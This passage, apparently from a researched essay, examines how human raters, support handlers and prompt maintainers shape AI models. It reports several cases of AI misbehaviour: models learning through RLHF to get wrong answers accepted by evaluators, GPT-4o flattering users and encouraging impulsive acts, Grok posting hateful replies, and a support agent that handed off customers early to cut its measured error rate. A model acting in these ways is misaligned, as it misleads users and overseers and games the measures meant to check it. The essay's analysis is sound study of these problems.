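Juzek and Ward left out "delve" and other notorious words in their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of abstracts, one from before fine-tuning and preference training and one from after. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the earlier one. The second figure amounts to about one use in the whole sample, so the increase is large but its exact size is uncertain. They then recruited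 400 people, 90 percent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to compare abstracts containing many or few of the words the later version used more.

Participants chose the abstracts with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though only about 210 people gave them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between texts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. By that measure, the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could well be chance. Participants chose abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the biggest increase, only 46.6 percent of the time.

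Even a firm result would not have settled the claim about Africa, because the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States and the researchers didn't train a model on the participants' choices. Public information about ChatGPT's raters doesn't help much. About half of InstructGPT's contractors were in Southeast Asia. OpenAI did use workers in Kenya, as Time magazine reported in 2023, but the report was about making ChatGPT less toxic, which need not involve choosing the better-written reply.

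A model's favourite words may also have other sources, such as fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* found that OLMo, when asked to pick a word, never said "serendipity" before fine-tuning but began to afterwards, even though the word was rare in the data from the later training stages. Preference training then reduced the habit to 7 percent of answers, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 percent.

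Juzek and Ward suggest that raters anywhere may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they have to judge unfamiliar text quickly. If so, a rater in Ohio on the same deadline would reward those words too, and giving raters more time per task might change a model's vocabulary more than recruiting in another country. The popular claim remains possible but unproven. To test it, researchers could train one copy of a model on Nigerian raters' choices and another on British raters' choices, with both groups working under the same conditions, then count how often each copy uses those words.

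### Looking right and being right

A more serious worry is that models learn to convince raters instead of giving correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is usually cited as evidence. In its study, evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long stories and by 18.3 percent on programming problems, although the model had not improved at either task.

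In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults. The program had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original experiment, the trained model chose the same option, whether A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by arguing persuasively.

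They repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

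Chandna and colleagues found that the program had also cut off about a third of the problems in the programming experiment, but they did not rerun that experiment or repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their work greatly weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the risk plausible for future models.

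The reward model in the faulty experiment lacked text it needed, much like a rater who judges a refund promise without seeing the shop's policy. Chandna's results suggest that supplying the missing text can make training improve accuracy where before it taught nothing useful. In the corrected run, the model being trained also saw the full text, so a shop following the same approach would give the policy and the order date to both the agent and the rater.

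Shapira and colleagues describe earlier evidence that raters cause sycophancy as mostly observational, including an influential study that Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. That work documented sycophancy after preference training but didn't clearly separate the effects of the learned reward, the training method and their interaction. Shapira's team tested reward models, and no experiment has yet tested the raters themselves. Researchers could collect labels on the same replies from people who hold the user's false belief and from people who don't, then train a separate copy of the model on each set.

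### From small models to commercial agents

Small open models may not have the habits that people want to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted uses of a Mandarin construction that has become a tic of AI writing. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, while human writers used it 0.9 times. Of twelve open model versions with 7 to 8 billion weights, ten used it less than 0.5 times, below the human rate. Researchers looking for the habit's cause in those models would find almost nothing, whatever had caused it in the commercial ones.

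Size can also affect how much a model retains from pretraining. When Christian's team compared Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew as the models got larger. Experiments on models with 2 or 3 billion weights may therefore understate how strongly pretraining limits the effect of raters' judgments on a commercial model, although a large laboratory also has many more labels to overcome that limit.

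These experiments are also limited because the models mostly wrote a single reply to a single prompt. A support agent looks up orders, changes bookings and works through several steps before anyone rates it. If the rater sees only the final message, the label doesn't directly show which step went wrong. None of these experiments measured what an agent learns from that kind of feedback.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a rare result from commercial models. A team at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The team compared them with the released models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that invited cheating. The scores were very similar, which surprised the researchers. They caution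 that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

Like the work on small models, this finding suggests that fine-tuning plays a larger role than many accounts of RLHF give it. Human feedback may still have had a strong influence, because people can also write or correct the answers used for fine-tuning. If they did so for Gemini, the workers who rewrote its answers may have affected its safety behaviour more than those who ranked them.

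## Studies of live customer support: what escalation handlers teach

Customer support staff rewrite AI answers every day while helping customers. Several companies have studied how to turn this work into training data, and two large experiments at Alibaba give evidence about the workers and customers.

### How a case reaches a handler

A case can pass from an AI agent to a person because the agent lacks the answer, the customer is getting angry, or a person watching decides to step in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied all three on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen support workers supervised an AI agent that answered routine chats, while 345 others answered every chat themselves.

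The researchers analysed 11,069 of the supervised chats. Monitoring software flagged the request as beyond the agent's abilities in 44 percent of them and detected frustration or doubt in 9 percent. Workers stepped in unprompted in another 12 percent, and the agent finished the remaining 35 percent alone. Routine chats made up about 6 percent of all chats in the experiment.

The information a handler receives depends on the software. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the handler in the same email thread. None of these features checks whether the handler has understood the case. If a summary leaves out a promise the agent made, the handler may unknowingly contradict that promise. The record would then look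 as if a human had deliberately overruled the agent.

### What a handoff leaves behind

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a broken suitcase zip. The agent says no, but the handler finds a luggage policy that covers it. The handler's reply is an example for the agent to copy. If the screen offered two drafts, the handler's choice between them is a preference label. A written reason, such as "zips count as moving parts", shows developers what went wrong, which the choice alone doesn't. If the agent's search never found the luggage policy, flagging the missing document may fix the answers to every later question about zips without any change to the model that writes the replies.

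*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system that sorts corrections in this way. When a chat passes to a human handler, the handler sees the agent's attempted answer and up to 50 help articles from its search, and marks the article that solves the problem. If that article ranked too low, the label trains the ranking model. If a business rule misled the agent, staff change the rule's conditions. If no article covers the question, the case goes to the people who maintain the search and the articles. The correction becomes a preference pair for the language model only if the agent had the right evidence and still chose wrongly.

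Before training the ranking model, the team dropped 14 of 506 groups of examples, some of them because the label came from a weak human correction. On 200 conversations held back for testing, the new ranking model raised the number handled correctly from 173 to 177 (86.5 to 88.5 percent). The training examples came from a curated set of past conversations, so this result doesn't show how much handlers contribute through the labels they add at handoff.

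Airbnb is similarly cautious with the edits its support staff make to AI-written case notes. According to *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), the system uses each edit immediately in its next prompt but checks it before training on it, because some edits reflect one person's taste or the needs of one case. If an edited note fails the check, a more powerful model rewrites it, so a "human correction" can enter the training data in words that no worker wrote.

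*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) reports that training on edits works better when developers use them as several types of feedback at once, although its tests relied on simulated users.

### Airbnb's pilot

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb that is the most detailed study of support staff as teachers. The workers answered customers themselves, with an AI system drafting replies for them, rather than taking cases over from an AI agent. But the pilot collected all four kinds of feedback in the suitcase example.

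Forty workers serving US customers took part, on a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 per worker per day. For each case, the worker:

- compared two drafts in random order and recorded how much better the preferred one was
- decided whether to use it and explained why
- scored the relevance of the documents behind the draft
- flagged any document the system had missed

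Human experts and a language model then compared these answers with what the worker had written to the customer. Software filtered out doubtful examples, and the company retrained the three models that search for documents, rank them and write replies. Each update took weeks, down from three months under the company's earlier method, in which people labelled old conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

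The filter removed 14 percent of the examples meant for the search and ranking models and 35 percent of those meant for the writing model. The search model found 70.8 percent of the relevant documents with the filter and 67.0 percent without it. Discarding about a third of the workers' feedback on replies hardly changed how helpful the replies were.

Airbnb reports much higher agreement for annotations made during live work:

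| Judgment | Offline | During live work |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Whether to use the draft | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Whether a document is relevant | 0.436 | 0.923 |

Agreement here measures how rarely a worker's annotation conflicts with the reply sent to the customer, as it does when a worker prefers draft A but sends draft B, or marks the cancellation policy as irrelevant and then applies it. A worker who misremembers a policy, marks the wrong document as relevant and gives the customer the wrong answer would still score perfectly. The figures therefore show only that workers' labels are consistent with how they handled the case.

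The improvement in preference judgments is also less certain. In a later experiment that used the same tool on about 2,000 cases, agreement on preferences was only about 67 percent, close to the offline figure. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Agreement on relevance stayed at about 95 percent.

That later experiment tested timing by having workers annotate some cases while they were still dealing with the customer and others afterwards. Timing made no real difference for three of the four annotations. For missing documents, agreement was 76.5 percent when workers annotated at once and 63.9 percent when they waited, probably because workers who have just searched for a policy remember which one it was. Zhao and colleagues recommend flagging missing documents immediately if the deadline allows and leaving the other three annotations until after the reply.

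The retrained models improved on every main measure:

| Measure | Before | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with workers' citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The offline labels alone produced 40 to 60 percent of each gain. The rest may come from the better quality of live labels, or from having more or fresher labels. Stronger models also gained less from this feedback. The same live data raised the helpfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 0.227, but that of a 70-billion-weight model by only 0.012.

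Airbnb built the system, ran the pilot and chose the measures, and no outside group has repeated the evaluation. At 11 cases a day each, 40 workers would reach 5,000 cases in about 12 working days, so the pilot can't show whether people would keep annotating carefully for a year. Zhao and colleagues list fatigue as a risk.

### The draft a worker prefers and the draft a worker sends

In the pilot, Airbnb trained one version of the writing model on clear preferences alone, and another only on preferred drafts that workers had also adopted.

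| Training data | Helpfulness | Match with workers' citations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Preferred drafts | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Preferred drafts that workers adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

The citation score is the number of documents that both the model and the worker cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites two documents, the worker cites three and they share one, the score is 1/4. Training on preferences made replies seem more helpful, but the documents they cited matched the workers' less closely. Adding the adoption filter improved the citations but removed two thirds of the helpfulness gain.

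A worker can prefer the warmer of two drafts, notice that both rely on the wrong policy, and write a new reply instead. Adopting a draft means sending it to a customer, who may hold the company to it. A company that wants its agent to be accurate as well as pleasant therefore has good reason to record what workers send. But adopted drafts may also come disproportionately from easy cases, in which the system had found the right document anyway, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

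The helpfulness score also calls for some caution because it comes partly from a model that Airbnb had trained on human preferences. Training the writing model on preferences may raise the score by teaching it to match those same preferences. The lower citation score has no such link to the training data, but the change is small and reported without a margin of error.

Preference training can also make an agent much worse at its job. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for Keeta, the food delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers had 280 cases in which the agent had made a confirmed mistake and another AI model had written a correction. When they used DPO to make the agent prefer the corrections, it began handing customers to a human in its first message. It completed 15 percent of simulated cases, down from 95 percent. A company that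 tracked only errors would have seen an improvement, because the share of conversations with a confirmed error fell from 4.1 to 1.9 percent as the agent handed over customers before it had much chance to make mistakes.

The team avoided this by giving a copy of the model the diagnosis and correction, then having the copy guide the original, word by word, on replies the original writes itself. The resulting agent completed 94 percent of cases with an error rate of 2.0 percent. Handlers didn't write these corrections, but a shop with a few hundred handler corrections would have a similarly small dataset and could run into the same problem.

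Jiang and colleagues use conversations from real handlers at Keeta only as examples of a sympathetic tone, because human staff have permissions the agent lacks and may be at a different point in the case. Early versions of the training data inserted handlers' messages into the agent's conversations, which risked teaching it to claim steps it had never taken or facts only a human could know. Now a model may copy a handler's way of reassuring someone, but must leave every action and business fact unchanged. This would also keep the agent from learning to repeat a handler's one-off refund.

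### Learning from the best support workers

An AI assistant can also pass skilled workers' habits on to their colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers as they gained access to such an assistant in stages. On average, workers with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster with a small decline in quality.

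In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34 percent. They found suggestive evidence that the assistant, which had learned from past support conversations, spread the practices of the more able workers. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn working habits from support staff and pass them on to others. But people could ignore the assistant's suggestions, so the study doesn't show that an agent working alone would apply those habits equally well.

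The final version also reports that gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which an individual worker seldom sees but which still appear often enough in the training data. Gains are presumably smaller for very rare problems, which may be the ones an AI agent most needs to hand over.

The people who supplied the knowledge gained least from it. Suppose an expert resolves three issues an hour and a novice two, and the firm pays per issue. If the assistant raises the novice's rate by 34 percent, to 2.68, the novice's pay rises by the same proportion. The expert's pay stays about the same, so the expert's lead shrinks from 50 percent to 12 percent. If the firm also pays a bonus to its top-ranked workers, some experts could lose it to colleagues who use the experts' phrases. The reported results cover productivity and include no extra payment to top workers for the conversations the assistant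 learned from.

In an experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some support workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Weaker workers benefited most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back.

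Ni and colleagues doubt that the best workers relied too much on the drafts, since those workers used them less than others did. In the logs, they spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly, which suggests that the assistant disrupted their routine. If a company keeps taking training examples from its best workers after giving them an assistant, those examples may no longer show their best work.

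### Handling time, ratings and what handlers write

The four annotations in Airbnb's pilot took a median of one to two minutes each, or roughly six minutes per case. At 11 cases a day, that adds about an hour of work. Airbnb reports that the annotators stayed about as productive as their colleagues. On Taobao, workers actively worked on the average chat for about four minutes, so the same annotations would more than double the work per chat.

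A handler with a target for handling time would have good reason to skip the missing-document flag first, because it helps only later customers, not the one who is waiting. But delay also harms this annotation more than any other. A company with strict time targets could therefore collect plenty of opinions about wording but learn little about the gaps in its documents.

None of these studies randomly assigned targets to handlers, so we can only infer how targets affect what handlers write from how they are paid. On Taobao, pay for ordinary chats depended on the number of chats multiplied by a quality score. Suppose a handler earns $2 a chat and can finish ten quick chats an hour or six careful ones. Before the quality score is applied, that is $20 an hour for quick work and $12 for careful work, so careful work pays as well only if it raises the score by two thirds. For routine chats that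 the AI agent could take, Taobao paid by volume alone, whether the agent or the worker finished the chat.

Workers responded differently depending on why they had taken over a chat. When the software had detected an upset customer, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handoff. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems impossible to save. The pay rule was the same for both kinds of handoff, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it gave workers no financial reason to persist. An agent trained on these replies might learn to sympathize with angry customers but do little to investigate their problems.

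Customers rated these chats 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that a human had handled throughout. The gap was 0.52 points when workers had stepped in unprompted, and there was no gap after technical handoffs. Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that early intervention matters, but the comparison exaggerates the damage because every customer in the first group had become upset. Customers in the matched chats had only started in a similar mood, and many probably stayed calm.

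Satisfaction targets give handlers a different incentive, to be quick and warm and to grant exceptions that the policy forbids. In Ni's experiment, ratings rose although no more problems were solved for good, so a handler can please customers without helping them more. Customers rated only 17 percent of Taobao chats, so a few pleased or angry people can decide a handler's score. If the company then trains its agent on the best-rated replies, it will favour the same habits, much as training on users' thumbs-up ratings would.

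### Errors that never reach a handler

Handlers mostly see cases that a person or a system has flagged. Suppose a shop's agent makes 1,000 errors a month. Half are obvious to the customer, such as an answer to the wrong question. The other half are hidden, such as a claim that the warranty excludes a repair it actually covers. Customers escalate 400 of the obvious errors but only 20 of the hidden ones.

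| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that reach a handler | 400 | 20 |
| Errors left if retraining fixes the same share that handlers saw | 100 | 480 |

Obvious and hidden errors are equally common, but handlers see 20 obvious errors for each hidden one. After retraining, the number of errors falls by 42 percent, from 1,000 to 580, while escalations fall by 76 percent, from 420 to about 99. Judging by escalations, the company would think its agent had improved far more than it had. Five sixths of the remaining errors would be ones that customers don't notice.

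Weighting can correct for this if the company knows how likely each kind of error is to escalate. Each hidden error that reaches a handler would count 25 times (1 / 0.04) and each obvious one 1.25 times (1 / 0.8), which restores the true total of 500 for each kind. Zhao and colleagues propose such weights for a related problem, in which workers choose which cases to annotate. But the company can't learn the 4 percent figure from escalated cases alone, and weighting can't recover an error that never escalates.

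The Taobao experiment suggests how much handlers can miss. In the chats that the agent finished alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem than after similar chats with a human, but they rated the agent 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's writing style lowered the ratings. The company couldn't have learned the cause from takeovers, because nobody took over these chats. Customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to come back, so repeat contacts wouldn't reveal hidden errors either.

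Keeta uses AI to look for failures beyond the escalated cases. An outside company's model continuously screens the agent's finished conversations and selects the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones and some that looked fine for detailed review, so that new kinds of failure can turn up. A low rating or a request for a human doesn't count as proof of an error.

After five rounds of training on the failures found this way, the model made confirmed errors in 2.0 percent of test conversations, compared with 4.6 percent for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace. Customer satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two. One possible reason is that customers don't notice many of the errors the inspection catches, although the errors came from simulated conversations and the satisfaction ratings from real ones. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet reported how well the inspecting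 model's verdicts match those of human reviewers, so errors that it shares or overlooks could remain.

### When companies hire support staff again

Some companies that cut support jobs have since started hiring again. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts…*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human support staff in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't like to announce them.

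The available surveys are inconclusive. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some or regretted the decision, a figure that combines two different outcomes. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,036 employed adults for SHL, a company that sells employment tests. Nearly one in five of the American respondents said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. In the whole US workforce of roughly 160 million, that share would be about 30 million people, but Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI job cuts in the tens of thousands. The survey also covers all occupations, so it is weak evidence about support staff.

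Rehiring experienced workers can affect what an agent learns, because they know things that transcripts and manuals leave out. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organisations spend too little time working out where people add value. A new recruit can follow the luggage policy once someone has found it, but may not know it exists.

Holtom suggests that a returning retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations and recommend improvements. The auditor could read chats that never escalated as well as those that did. In the shop with 1,000 errors a month, a random sample of 500 unescalated chats would contain about 30 errors, 25 of them hidden from the customer. The handlers would see fewer hidden errors than that in the whole month.

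## Incident reports and edit histories: what prompt maintainers change

A returning support worker who finds 30 errors in old chats has to pass them to someone who can change the agent. At a shop that rents its model from a laboratory, this is usually the prompt maintainer, who judges whether each error is likely to recur before adding or rewording an instruction. Ideally, the maintainer also tests the new prompt on old cases before releasing it, and removes the instruction once the agent no longer needs it.

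Edit histories record what people changed in thousands of prompts, but seldom what effect the changes had. Companies' incident reports describe the effects of only a few edits, all of which went badly wrong.

### A prompt that grows by complaint

After a year, the headphone shop's prompt might contain these lines:

1. Explain the policy behind every decision.
2. Refund faulty items for up to a year after purchase.
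3. Never promise a refund on an order older than 30 days. Offer store credit.
4. Keep replies under 40 words.

The maintainer added line 3 after the false promise on day 45, and line 4 after a customer complained about a rambling reply. Line 3 works for customers who have changed their minds. But if the headphones break on day 45, line 2 requires a refund and line 3 forbids it. The maintainer had only unwanted headphones in mind when adding line 3 but didn't write that down.

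Line 4 makes it hard for the agent to follow line 1, and also affects conversations that nobody complained about. If pairing the headphones with a phone takes six steps, an agent limited to 40 words may leave out two. A maintainer who tests only the case in the complaint would see both edits succeed.

The agent probably won't report the problem either. In *ConInstruct* (2025), language models were good at detecting conflicting instructions but mostly didn't mention the conflict when carrying them out. The shop might find that its agent refunds some broken headphones and refuses others.

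### How often developers explain and test their edits

Developers who keep prompts in a public code repository leave a record of each commit, which is a saved edit with a short message. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects up to August 2024. The models in those projects are long out of date, but developers may still work in the same way.

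Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9 percent) mentioned the prompt change. Most of these were as vague as "Tweak prompts", and only 62, about 7 percent of the total, gave any detail.

The researchers also looked for tests in 101 projects with documented prompt changes, and found only seven with test cases or example inputs they could use. In four, the output changed as the developer had intended. In two it stayed the same, and in one it changed in an unintended way. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits work. Developers may also have tested by hand, but hand testing leaves no test cases for the next maintainer to run.

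Contradictions were less common. A language model flagged 205 suspicious changes, and the researchers confirmed 15 as contradictions, about 1.2 percent of all changes. One prompt specified chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a later edit added "Keep it short!" If each edit independently carried that risk and nobody fixed the contradictions, a prompt would have a 45 percent chance of containing at least one after 50 edits.

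More recent studies are about coding agents, which start work by reading a project's instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories. Depending on the agent, 59 to 67 percent of the files had more than one commit. Of 100 later edits classified by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 removed some. Only about 15 percent of a sample of files covered security.

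By contrast, *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that 67.3 percent of instruction files for the coding tool Cursor never changed after their creation. The difference may partly come from the choice of projects, since *Agent READMEs* excluded those with fewer than five GitHub stars. Cursor also later replaced this file format, so developers may have abandoned some files. Most of the files (95.8 percent) had only one contributor, which means that many agents work under one person's unchecked judgment.

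Developers say they edit rules mostly to correct the AI. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78 percent of the 99 practitioners surveyed gave that reason, and they typically added a new prohibition instead of rewording an old rule. The team's records of 1,540 rule changes in 83 projects suggest different motives, mainly adding context and detail. But developers may have added some of that detail in response to errors they didn't mention in the commit message, and they may remember annoying errors better than routine additions.

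Cai's team also checked 160 rule changes and found that the project's files followed the rules 49 percent of the time before the update and 72 percent afterwards. Some of this increase would be expected regardless of what the agent did, because the earlier files were written before the rules were reworded. The comparison also doesn't measure side effects on other work. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to compare code quality after different kinds of edit, which would come closer to measuring those effects.

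Longer instructions don't necessarily make a better agent. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files generally didn't help coding agents complete more tasks but made them over 20 percent more expensive to run.

### Why old rules survive

Instruction files usually grow until someone rewrites them. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. After a rewrite, files grew faster than before.

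Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added a rule. To delete it safely, they need to know its purpose and find that it no longer serves one. The chance of deletion at a given age is therefore roughly

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

Here a is the rule's age in commits, ρ(a) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for it, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. Chakrabarti estimates that ρ(a) halves about every three commits.

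For example, a new rule might have a 6 percent chance of deletion at the first commit, with that chance shrinking by a fifth at each later commit. The chances would then add up to only about 30 percent, however long the project lasted, and about 74 percent of rules would never be deleted individually. If the chance stayed at 6 percent, every rule would eventually be deleted. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5 percent of rules survive.

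Old rules might also survive because they are the useful ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea and found it fitted the data worse, but he acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational. People deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's. This fits the forgetting theory, but people may also have been reluctant to delete a colleague's work.

To test the theory, he had AI models maintain prompts over 51 rounds. Without comments, the prompts ended up 211 percent larger than the reference version. When the maintainers could record why they had added each instruction, the prompts ended up 1.4 percent larger and met the same share of hidden requirements, 44 percent. Real maintainers recorded a reason for only 0.9 percent of instructions. In the headphone shop, the comment "for unwanted items only" beside line 3 would have helped the next maintainer resolve its conflict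 with line 2.

Limiting a file's length is less effective if the rules can move elsewhere. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) follows one project for 41 days. The project's main instruction file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, and the developer then capped its length. The file shrank, but rules moved into other files, and the combined length of all the files kept growing, to 17,366 words. The developer manually cut that total by a third, after which it grew by 27 percent.

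### Who maintains prompts

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 people who build products from existing models by writing prompts and integrating the models into software. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. The five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) had similarly varied jobs, and their products included banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. Their jobs don't show what training, if any, people in either study had in writing prompts. Both samples are small and consist of professionals, so they may miss people such as support leads who edit prompts between other duties.

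The same person often reports a failure and decides what to do about it. In the team described in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), an engineer whose AI-written code gets a critical comment asks, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" If so, the engineer writes a rule. Colleagues review the edit before it takes effect and settle any conflict with existing rules, so more than one person shapes the rules, unlike in most of the Cursor files.

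### Inside commercial prompts

Commercial prompts are harder to study because most providers keep them confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026). In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) therefore relied mainly on leaked and reconstructed texts, whose accuracy they couldn't verify. Of the 407 prompts they collected from 62 companies, 286 contain both instructions to be concise and instructions to be thorough. Many of these pairs may be consistent, since a prompt can require short chat replies and thorough reports.

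In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) found clearer conflicts in the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One part contains an instruction to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code include one to "NEVER use" it. Mason counts four such contradictions and suspects that different teams wrote the parts, or wrote them at different times. He studied only the text, not the agent's behaviour. A sensible reader might treat the second instruction as an exception to the first, but the maintainers had left the model to work that out.

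Most of the text in the leaked prompts concerns tools. Patsakis and colleagues counted 639 strongly worded lines about using tools and 56 about harmful content. Readers of official releases may get a different impression, because safety policy made up about 35 percent of the words in five prompts that Anthropic published, compared with 9 percent in the much longer leaked versions.

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that system prompts are more like configuration files than statements of values. That fits the word counts, but an instruction about tone can still change which opinions an agent expresses.

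### Grok's political replies

Incident reports cover only failures that became public, and companies choose what to disclose. Failures by xAI's chatbot Grok are easy to see because it replies publicly on the social network X, whereas a support agent that wrongly refuses refunds does so in private chats. The known cases therefore show how prompt changes can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

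In May 2025, Grok began bringing up allegations of white genocide in South Africa in replies on almost any subject. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had made the change at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

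xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could check them. Newsday found an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Publication didn't prevent the next failure.

Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added a public instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Grok later posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed the failure on a separate code update late on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

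xAI tested the instructions to find which lines had caused the trouble, and named three in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. The company said these lines had made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Matching the tone is harmless in a friendly conversation about football, but in a hateful thread it can mean agreeing with the hatred.

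*xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that the lines xAI blamed were separate from the public edit made a day earlier. That edit encouraged similar behaviour, so it may have contributed too. Someone who checked only the published prompt would have missed the old instructions, because other code had reintroduced them.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic missed their failures

The sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came from training, and the company edited the prompt as an emergency fix until it restored the older model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no release test for it, and its other tests looked good.

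The uneasy expert testers didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI therefore weighed a vague objection against favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". It says the prompt edit reduced much of the harm, but it gives no figures.

Anthropic's case is closer to the shop's 40-word limit. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints to three changes, one of them a prompt edit. Because the new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, staff limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and the company released the edit on 16 April.

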